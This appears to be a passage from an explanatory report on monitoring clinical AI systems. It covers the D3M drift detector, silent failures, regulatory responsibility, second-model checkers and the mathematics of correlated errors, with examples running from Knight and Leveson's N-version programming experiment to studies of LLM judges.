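Some methods try to detect a fall in performance without reports or any other labels. Nguyen and colleagues developed one called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which looks for new cases on which slightly different versions of the same model would give different answers. The versions should mostly agree about a type of patient if the training data was enough to determine how to handle it. Otherwise, they can differ more, and the model is more likely to be wrong.

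1. **Training.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each patient instead of one fixed output. The model's official prediction is based on the average over that range.
2. **Sampling.** The monitor takes a batch of patients who resemble those in the training data but were not used in training. For each patient it draws 5,000 alternative predictions from the last layer, making 5,000 sets of predictions for the batch. It finds the set that differs most from the official predictions and records the share of patients on whom they differ.
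3. **Building the reference.** The monitor repeats this for 1,000 batches. The 1,000 results show how much disagreement is normal.
4. **Monitoring.** In the hospital, the monitor does the same with each batch of new patients. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is in the top 5% of the reference results, or whatever share the hospital has chosen.

Suppose a batch has 200 patients and the most different set of predictions disagrees with the official ones on 30 of them, or 15%. If only 5% of the reference batches had 12% or more disagreement, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs no correct answers after training, and the hospital does not have to store the training data.

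Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M. This version searches all models of a given type that are accurate on the original data, instead of drawing samples, and picks the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. The proofs assume that there are only two possible answers, that cases are independent, and that there is no concept drift. Under these assumptions, and with enough training data, the false-alarm rate under harmless changes is at most slightly above the chosen level. The method will also probably detect a harmful change if the batch is large enough and the greatest possible disagreement is higher on the new patients than on the old ones.

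If disagreement is no higher on the new patients, collecting data from more of them does not help, and the chance of an alarm stays about as low as the false-alarm rate. The paper shows that this can happen when the deployed model was not very accurate to begin with. Because of its assumption about concept drift, D3M would also not notice the new definition of sepsis. In practice, D3M only approximates the ideal search, so the guarantees do not strictly cover the version a hospital would run.

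The test results are promising for large batches. In one experiment, the team trained a heart disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then applied it to patients from Switzerland and a US veterans' hospital, where it was less accurate. In another, they applied a model that looks for cancer in lymph node images at a new hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, with the false-alarm rate held below 10%.

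| Cases in the batch | Heart disease | Cancer in lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% |

Results on small batches of heart patients varied greatly between training runs. With 50 patients, a simpler method that learns to tell new data from old detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 69% for D3M. But that method reacts to any change in the inputs, while D3M should be better at ignoring harmless ones. The hospital mortality data support this. Patients changed between 2018 and 2021 without worsening the model's performance, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods.

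The team also trained a mortality model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included patients over 85, who were nearly ten times as likely to die. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. A simple check of the patients' ages would have detected it too.

These detection rates may be higher than a hospital would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well the method detected the known fall in performance, and they left out training runs with too many false alarms. A hospital could check for false alarms in advance, but it would have no examples of future faults to use in tuning the settings. The hospital also could not add D3M to most commercial products on its own, because the method needs access to the inside of the model.

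### Wrong answers far from the threshold

D3M measures a form of uncertainty, so it gives little signal when a model is confidently wrong. If nearly all the alternative predictions for a patient match the official one, that patient adds almost nothing to the disagreement. Simpler monitors that send borderline predictions to a human have the same weakness.

*Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how often this happens when part of a model's input is missing. Its example is a model that estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A value of 40% or less indicates one type of heart failure. The model uses both an echocardiogram (an ultrasound video of the heart) and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Most clinics can do an ECG, but many lack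 the equipment or staff for an echocardiogram.

The method applies to patients whom the model puts on the correct side of the 40% threshold with both inputs but on the wrong side when one is missing. The failure is "loud" if the wrong prediction is close to 40% and "silent" if it is far away. Suppose a patient's true value is 30%, and predictions within 5 points of the threshold go to a doctor for review. If the model predicts 42% without the echocardiogram, the doctor may catch the mistake. If it predicts 55%, the patient looks clearly healthy and nobody reviews the case.

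Bui and colleagues tested the method on artificial data designed to make the echocardiogram much more informative than the ECG. Losing the echocardiogram increased the average error about three times as much as losing the ECG. But about 31% of failures were silent without the echocardiogram, and about 32% without the ECG. The importance of an input therefore does not show what share of failures will be silent when it is missing.

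The 31% and 32% do not estimate how often silent failures happen in real patients. The team also ran a model on 245 real cases, where leaving out the echocardiogram raised the average error from 10.3 to 18.6 percentage points, but they had not yet measured how many of those failures were silent. They acknowledge that distance from the threshold is only a rough substitute for confidence.

Still, the artificial data show how a confidence monitor can miss a substantial share of failures even when it works as designed. Input monitoring would help in this case, because software can easily check whether the echocardiogram is missing. It would not help if the echocardiogram were present but the model misread it with high confidence. Finding that error requires information from outside the model, such as a later diagnosis or a second opinion.

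### Who has to monitor

In the UK, manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring their devices after sale. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, regulations made in 2024 strengthened this duty by requiring a surveillance system that is proportionate to the device's risk and runs throughout the device's lifetime. Radiology departments are responsible for monitoring the software locally, and under an NHS safety standard they should check that the supplier has a proper surveillance system.

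The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices throughout each device's lifetime. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions, but this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

The US has rules on reporting adverse events, and the FDA can order further surveillance of particular devices, but there is no general duty to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

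US hospitals have argued that manufacturers should do this monitoring. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, hospitals and medical groups replied that many of them lacked the resources to do it, according to MedTech Dive. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association asked for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and developers (AHA, 2025).

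The question came up again in August 2026, when the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. These devices are harder to monitor because they can give different answers to the same question. Many would also run on a general-purpose model from another company, and the law firm Katten notes that manufacturers may need to monitor that underlying model as well as their own. An update to the underlying model could change a device's answers even if the manufacturer changed nothing.

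The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers' groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. ATA Action, a telehealth group, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

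The providers have a good case on expertise and access, since only the maker can build a method like D3M into a product. But a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has upgraded its scanners, and the hospital holds the reports and diagnoses that show whether the software was right. If the manufacturer does all the monitoring, it needs those records, and the hospital has to trust a company to report faults in its own product. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities and argued that each should be accountable for its own part.

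## Using a second model as a checker: what disagreement reveals and agreement hides

Monitoring rarely shows whether today's answer about one patient is wrong, but a second model can help by examining the same case. As in differential testing, if the two models disagree about whether a scan shows a bleed, one of them is wrong, but they may also agree because they share a mistake.

### The argument for a checker

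The argument for using a second model as a checker has three premises:

1. The checker is usually right in the cases where the primary model is wrong.
2. The models disagree rarely enough for people to review every disagreement.
3. The reviewers usually work out which model is right.

A checker can be accurate overall and still miss the errors it is meant to catch. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with 100 AI-written notes, five of them unsafe. One checker passes all 100 notes. Another flags all five unsafe notes but also wrongly flags five safe ones. Both agree with clinicians on 95 notes, though the first is useless for finding unsafe notes.

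Real checkers can be nearly as bad as the useless one. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which AI judges assessed a system that advises on children's care. The judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

### Calculating false agreement and the catch rate

Let p₁ be the primary model's error rate and p₂ the checker's. For each case, let E₁ be 1 if the primary model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define E₂ the same way for the checker. E₁ has mean p₁ and standard deviation √(p₁(1 − p₁)), and E₂ has mean p₂ and standard deviation √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

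The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong agree. The average of E₁E₂ is therefore the rate of false agreement.

The error correlation ρ is this average minus the product of the two error rates, divided by both standard deviations:

ρ = (false agreement − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging gives

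false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same cases. The checker flags every primary error except the false agreements, so

catch rate = 1 − false agreement ÷ p₁

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true, using only the false statements. A hospital could likewise use only scans that show a bleed. The formula would then give the share of bleeds that both models miss, which matters more than the share of scans on which both raise a false alarm.

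The rate of false agreement can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because both models have to be wrong. This guarantees a minimum catch rate when the checker is the more accurate model. If the primary model is wrong 5% of the time and the checker 2%, the checker catches at least 60% of the primary model's errors, however much their errors overlap. A hospital with such a checker would have to explain why it doesn't use it as the primary model, though cost or speed might be a good reason. If the checker is the less accurate model, it isn't guaranteed to catch any of the primary model's errors.

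### An example with 100,000 cases

Suppose a primary model is wrong in 2,000 of 100,000 cases (2%) and its checker is wrong in 5,000 (5%). If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong in 100 cases (2% × 5% = 0.1%). The checker catches the other 1,900 primary errors, a catch rate of 95%. The models also disagree in the 4,900 cases where only the checker is wrong, so reviewers receive 6,800 flagged cases, of which 28% are primary errors.

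Now suppose ρ is 0.3, close to the average of about 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models' answers in one comparison. The square root in the formula is about 0.0305, so

false agreement ≈ 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.0305 ≈ 0.0102

That is about 1,015 cases, and the catch rate falls to 49%. The checker is still wrong in only 5% of all cases, but in 51% of the cases where the primary model is wrong.

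The table adds some other combinations, with the primary model's error rate fixed at 2%.

| Checker's error rate | ρ | False agreements | Catch rate | Cases flagged | Flags that are primary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 100 | 95% | 6,800 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 405 | 80% | 6,190 | 26% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1,015 | 49% | 4,969 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.62 (the maximum) | 2,000 | 0% | 3,000 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 628 | 69% | 2,744 | 50% |
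| 20% | 0.1 | 960 | 52% | 20,080 | 5% |

As the correlation rises, the models disagree less often. If disagreements fell from 6,800 to 5,000 because the checker had stopped catching half the errors, a hospital might wrongly conclude that its software had improved.

The last row shows the drawback of choosing a checker only because it fails differently from the primary model. This checker's errors overlap less, but it makes so many more of them that it catches about as many primary errors as the checker with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.3, and it creates four times as many reviews. A catch rate also means little without the number of flags, because a checker that flagged cases by coin toss would catch 50% of the errors but flag 50,000 cases.

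Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. In this example, 2% of all the primary model's answers are wrong, but when the models agree, only 0.1% are wrong if ρ is 0 and 1.1% if ρ is 0.3. The error rate among agreed answers can be much higher on hard tasks. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3, on medical diagnosis, and found that diagnoses on which the two agreed were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another. More than one agreed diagnosis in five was wrong on the second dataset, though the paper calls agreement a "robust validation signal".

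### Questions with many possible answers

The formula must change when a question has more than two possible answers, because both models can be wrong and still disagree. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, but the primary model diagnoses pneumonia and the checker diagnoses heart failure. The disagreement flags the case even though neither model found the clot.

For such tasks, the formula gives the share of cases in which both models are wrong, and false agreement is only the part in which they give the same wrong answer. If the models gave different wrong answers in half of the example's 1,015 shared errors, the catch rate would be about 75% instead of 49%. Their disagreement helps only if reviewers consider answers that neither model gave. A reviewer who chooses only between pneumonia and heart failure will still miss the clot.

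Many checkers read the primary model's answer and decide whether it is acceptable, rather than answering the original question themselves. This turns the task back into a yes-or-no question. Gorbett and colleagues studied models that judged the same statements separately, and they caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

### Reviewing the disagreements

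At five minutes a case, reviewing 6,800 disagreements takes about 570 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all 100,000 cases. But the reviewers also have to judge the disagreements correctly.

Suppose the reviewers resolve 90% of disagreements correctly. With ρ = 0, they fix 1,710 of the 1,900 primary errors they receive but overturn 490 correct answers. Adding the 190 errors they fail to fix and the 100 false agreements gives 780 errors, down from 2,000. With ρ = 0.3, the total is about 1,510. If the reviewers are right only 80% of the time and ρ is 0.3, the total is about 2,010, slightly more than with no checker. This calculation treats every error as equally harmful, which is unrealistic if most of the new errors are false alarms. But the 80% figure is plausible, because cases on which two models disagree are often hard for people too.

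Experts also disagree about which flags matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists then judged which flags were meaningful. They worked from identical transcripts and guidelines, but their agreement was only slight to fair. The primary model's answer can also mislead reviewers. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Reviewers should therefore judge a flagged case before they see what either model said about it.

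A capable checker can still produce a long list of flags. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, asked GPT-6 Astra to look for faults in whole prediction models instead of single cases. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 stroke models, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs (96%). It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real that was too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described problems the program could not find in the model. A program can dismiss such reports in seconds, but when a checker flags single cases, a clinician has to look at each flagged patient.

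### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

Researchers at Stanford University built the Ensembled Monitoring Model to check software that detects bleeding inside the skull (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*). It consists of five neural networks, or sub-models, trained on 18,370 public head CT scans to detect bleeds. Unlike D3M, it doesn't need access to the inner workings of the product it checks. It also produces its result while the radiologist is reading the scan, whereas RADAR has to wait for the final report.

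Each sub-model separately classifies the scan as showing a bleed or not. The monitor counts how many agree with the primary model's answer and shows the radiologist how much confidence to place in it.

| Sub-models that agree with the primary model | If the primary model reported a bleed | If the primary model reported no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
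| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

"Decreased confidence" alerts the radiologist to read the scan with particular care. If the primary model has missed a bleed, the radiologist gets this alert only if all five sub-models find the bleed.

The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from its own institution, using an FDA-cleared commercial bleed detector as the primary model. The preprint gives the following counts.

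| Primary model's answer | All five sub-models agreed | At least one disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,479 | 848 | 2,327 |
| Missed bleed | 117 | 415 | 532 |
| False alarm | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Total | 1,617 | 1,302 | 2,919 |

In 138 cases, the primary model was wrong and all five sub-models agreed with it. These cases make up 23% of the primary model's 592 errors, and most involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Fang and colleagues describe them as 4% of cases, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, an announcement of the journal version, repeats the figure. That percentage is a share of all 2,919 scans, most of which the primary model got right.

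Agreement was still informative. The primary model was wrong in 8.5% of the cases where all five sub-models agreed with it, and in 35% of the other cases. But the 138 shared errors are worse than ordinary silent failures, because the monitor's output would have encouraged the radiologist to trust a wrong answer more. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

The monitor also failed to flag many errors even when its sub-models did not all agree. The preprint's accuracy gains imply that only about 19% of the missed bleeds, or roughly 100 of the 532, would have triggered a "decreased confidence" alert. Another 117 would have shown "increased confidence". In the remaining 315 or so, at least one sub-model had found the bleed, but the radiologist would have seen only "similar confidence".

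A lower alert threshold would catch more of these bleeds but raise more false alarms. Fang and colleagues measured this trade-off at three levels of prevalence. In the table, the gain is the relative increase in accuracy for that type of answer, assuming radiologists correct every error they are alerted to. False alarms are alerts about correct answers.

| Scans with a bleed | Gain when the primary model reported a bleed | False alarms | Gain when it reported no bleed | False alarms |
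|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% gain looks large partly because it starts from a low base. When only 5% of scans show a bleed, about 46% of the bleeds the primary model reports are real, and the monitor would raise this to about 63%. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that one of the lead researchers considered the monitor especially helpful with false positives.

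A 2026 policy brief by members of the team, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues), is less positive about scans that the primary model has cleared. It concludes that at low prevalence the false alarms often outweigh the improvement. That judgment depends on how much a missed bleed matters, and comparing 1.4% with 0.41% treats an unnecessary second look as equal to a missed bleed. In 10,000 scans with a prevalence of 5%, the percentages work out at about 140 false alarms and 38 missed bleeds found. A radiologist would find one missed bleed for roughly every five alerts, which many hospitals might consider a good use of time.

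It is also unclear which departments would benefit most. The Stanford announcement links the 30% prevalence to emergency departments, but the preprint reports bleeds in only 6.5% of emergency scans, compared with 35% of inpatient scans. According to the policy brief, the monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race, and each new use needs labelled training data.

*Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, by Carey, describes a different kind of monitor from the same laboratory, which measures how much a scan differs from scans that a vendor's detector had correctly cleared. The detector had missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. The monitor raised sensitivity to 75% or 81%, depending on the threshold, with moderate increases in false positives. It therefore caught about a third to a half of the missed bleeds.

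### Correct and erroneous versions of the same note

Language models can check clinical notes, but a model that catches many errors may do so only because it flags most notes. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested for this with pairs of nearly identical notes, one correct and one with an error in a single sentence, such as the wrong diagnosis or the wrong bacterium. The models received one note at a time and had to classify it as correct or as containing an error.

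The study tested 15 open models on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each pair had one note with an error and one correct note, and a model got the pair right only if it flagged the first and cleared the second. Tossing a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. The table shows the best two models and three others.

| Model | Erroneous notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Both notes right | Same label for both notes (approximate) |
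|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 65% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% | 75% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 86% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 92% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. The share of erroneous notes flagged equals the share of pairs the model got right plus the share in which it flagged both notes. The share of correct notes cleared equals the share of pairs it got right plus the share in which it cleared both. Adding these two shares and subtracting twice the share of pairs it got right gives the share of pairs in which it gave both notes the same label.

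A model can score below 25%, the rate expected from coin tosses, even if it can detect some errors. Coin tosses are independent, but the two notes share almost all their text, so a model inclined to flag one will usually flag the other. When Qwen 3-32B did give the notes different labels, the labels were correct about four times in five. Its general tendency to flag notes mostly hid its ability to detect some errors.

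The models also often found the right place in the text. In one of the English sets, when a model flagged both notes, it quoted the erroneous sentence in about 70% of cases on average. In 38% of cases, it also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note as evidence of an error. A reviewer who saw only the first quotation might think the model had understood the mistake.

Common scores such as F1 can hide all of this. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, so a program that flags every note scores 0.67 when half of the notes contain errors. In the same English set, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right.

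If 2% of a hospital's 100,000 notes contained an error, a checker with Qwen 3-32B's average detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 1,390 of the 2,000 erroneous notes and about 47,600 of the 98,000 correct ones. Only 2.8% of the flagged notes would contain an error, compared with 2% of notes picked at random.

Newer and larger models may do much better. Zhang and Beheshti also tested GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from August 2025, on one English set. It got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. The study also used only errors that researchers had inserted by changing a sentence, and errors in real notes may be easier or harder to find.

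Instructions can change a checker's behaviour as much as the choice of model. Seven of the 15 models switched from flagging most notes to clearing most notes in at least one set when told to be cautious about reporting errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations. In that audit, changing only the AI judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A catch rate therefore applies only to a specific model with its exact instructions, and a hospital that changes either has to measure the rate again.

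### Checking a note against its source

The models in the paired-notes study had to recognise errors from medical knowledge alone. Checking is easier when the model can compare the note with a transcript of the consultation. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that AI judges given this kind of source detected added or altered content well.

Missing content is much harder to detect. Eight judge designs did only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. When a scribe leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, everything that remains in the note may be true, and a checker that reads it line by line will find nothing wrong.

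*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested ways to fix this. Rewording the instructions and letting several judges vote did not make detection good enough to use. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help. One version of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, so it would still pass most of the incomplete notes.

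### Reviewing a sample of agreements

Reviewing only the cases where the two models disagree cannot show how many errors they share. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases where the models agree, and that they do so without seeing the checker's verdict.

Such a sample can be fairly small. In the 100,000-case example, reviewing 1,000 random agreements would take clinicians about 83 hours at five minutes each. They can expect to find about one error if the models' errors are unrelated, and about 11 if ρ is 0.3. That difference is usually enough to tell a checker that catches 95% of the primary model's errors from one that catches only half, even though both checkers have the same error rate.

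## Whether two models make independent errors

A checker catches far fewer errors when its mistakes overlap with the primary model's, so it matters whether models from different developers fail independently. Engineers faced the same question in the 1970s and 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several separately written programs run together and vote on the answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* gives the example of the Airbus A310, which ran two different programs to control its wing slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also wanted to use such programs for differential testing and accept every answer on which they agreed. In each case, engineers assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

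### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

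The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already passed several million tests in an earlier study. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Pairing programs from different universities did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

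Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180 degrees. Other programs had faults that looked unrelated but made them fail on the same unusual inputs. Knight and Leveson suggest that common mistakes may also be the most likely to survive testing, because testers find the simpler mistakes first.

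Algirdas Avižienis and several of his former students, who supported N-version programming, objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. They also said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. The critics had also counted faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, with 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

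The reply is convincing on the main point, but the effect may be unusually large in this case. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes *error masking*. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition changes the output only when all the others are false. If that happens for 10% of inputs, the visible failures of two such programs all fall within the same 10%, so they coincide ten times as often as chance would suggest, even if the underlying mistakes are unrelated. The anti-missile program contains many such steps, and Bishop thinks it could be close to a worst case. Software that calls a chest X-ray abnormal if it sees any of several findings has the same structure. However, shared failures also limited the benefit of voting in the NASA programs, which had little scope for masking.

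Voting helped in both experiments. In the anti-missile experiment, the average single program failed about 700 times per million tests, while the average group of three, using the majority's answer, failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. Estimates of how much voting reduced failures in the NASA experiment range from 4-fold, in Bishop's review, to 30-fold, in Knight and Leveson's reply.

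### Why separate development does not give independent failures

Bishop summarises a mathematical explanation that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. If mistakes are more likely on some inputs than on others, separately written programs will fail together more often than they would by chance. The argument also applies to trained models.

A particular way of developing software could produce many different models, and θ(x) is the share of all these possible models that fail on input x. θ might be 0.001 for an obvious bleed and 0.5 for a very faint one. A company that builds one model in effect picks one of the possible models at random.

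1. On a given input x, one model fails with probability θ(x).
2. A second model, built separately, also fails on x with probability θ(x). Neither choice affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Across all inputs, one model's failure rate is the average of θ, and the rate at which both fail is the average of θ².
4. The variance of θ is, by definition, the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ. Therefore

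P(both fail) = (mean θ)² + Var(θ)

Independent failures would give only the first term. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Two teams can therefore work in isolation and still produce models that fail together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose every model is right on the same 96,000 of 100,000 cases and has a 50% chance of being wrong on each of the other 4,000. Each model then makes about 2,000 errors, an error rate of 2%. If errors were independent across all cases, two models would both be wrong in 2% of 2% of cases, or 40. Instead, both are wrong in a quarter of the 4,000 hard cases, or 1,000. The additional 960 come from the variance of θ. A checker like this would catch only half of the primary model's errors, even though the two models' errors are independent within the hard cases. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p), where p is the mean of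 θ, gives the error correlation ρ in the false-agreement formula, which is about 0.49 here.

The value of θ depends on how developers build the models as well as on the input. A scan that every radiologist finds easy can have a high θ if the developers all trained their models on the same unrepresentative images.

### Using deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller refined this theory in 1989 by letting the two developers use different methods. An input can then be hard for one method, with difficulty θ_A, and easy for the other, with difficulty θ_B. The same reasoning gives

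P(both fail) = mean θ_A × mean θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can be zero or negative if they are not. In the example above, suppose a second method also has 4,000 hard cases. If only 2,000 of them are hard for the first method too, both models are wrong in about 500 cases, and the checker catches 75% of the primary model's errors instead of 50%. If none of the hard cases overlap, the checker catches all of the primary model's errors.

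Bishop reports an experiment with nuclear reactor protection software in which some pairs of faults coincided less often than expected by chance. In those pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong on the same input. Similarly, a bleed detector whose errors are nearly all missed bleeds would rarely be wrong on the same case as a checker whose errors are nearly all false alarms, though reviewers would have to deal with the false alarms.

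Even very different systems can make errors on the same inputs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared how well language models and "decision models", which output only a probability for each permitted answer, judged whether pieces of writing met particular criteria. The language models repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. Sending the decision models' uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

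Only one of the nine test sets was medical, and some of the "errors" may be differences in how strictly people and models use a rating scale. One of the decision models is itself a language model that its developers retrained to output probabilities, so it may have kept many of the original model's mistakes. A hospital that wants a different method needs to check what a product was built from as well as what kind of output it gives.

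### Correlated errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on 14,042 general-knowledge questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

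Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, tended to make more similar errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to choose a checker, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match those of the model it checks. Shared origins can also be hard to see. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement that the two were related.

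These percentages apply only to questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often that happens. They matter most for questions with several possible answers, such as a choice between diagnoses. With an error correlation of 0.3, the primary model and checker in the earlier example were both wrong in 1,015 of 100,000 cases. If each case had three wrong answers and the models chose among them at random, they would agree in about 338 of those cases, and the checker would catch 83% of the primary model's errors. If they chose the same wrong answer in 60% of the 1,015 cases, the checker would catch only 70%.

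Shared errors also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, mistakes that other models shared with it counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one used as the key, especially those from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned error correlations into a number of independent votes. The tasks were not medical. In the main one, nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The formula for the effective number of votes is

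n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of models and φ̄ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The k models count as k votes if their errors are unrelated (φ̄ = 0), and as one vote if they always fail together (φ̄ = 1). Kohli measured φ̄ = 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

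On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the majority did worse than the best model.

The panel looks more useful for flagging errors than for voting. The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority answer was wrong on 280 items, so a rule that sent every item without a unanimous answer to a person would have caught 251 of those errors, or 90%. But it would have sent 681 of the 1,000 items for human review, too many for most hospitals.

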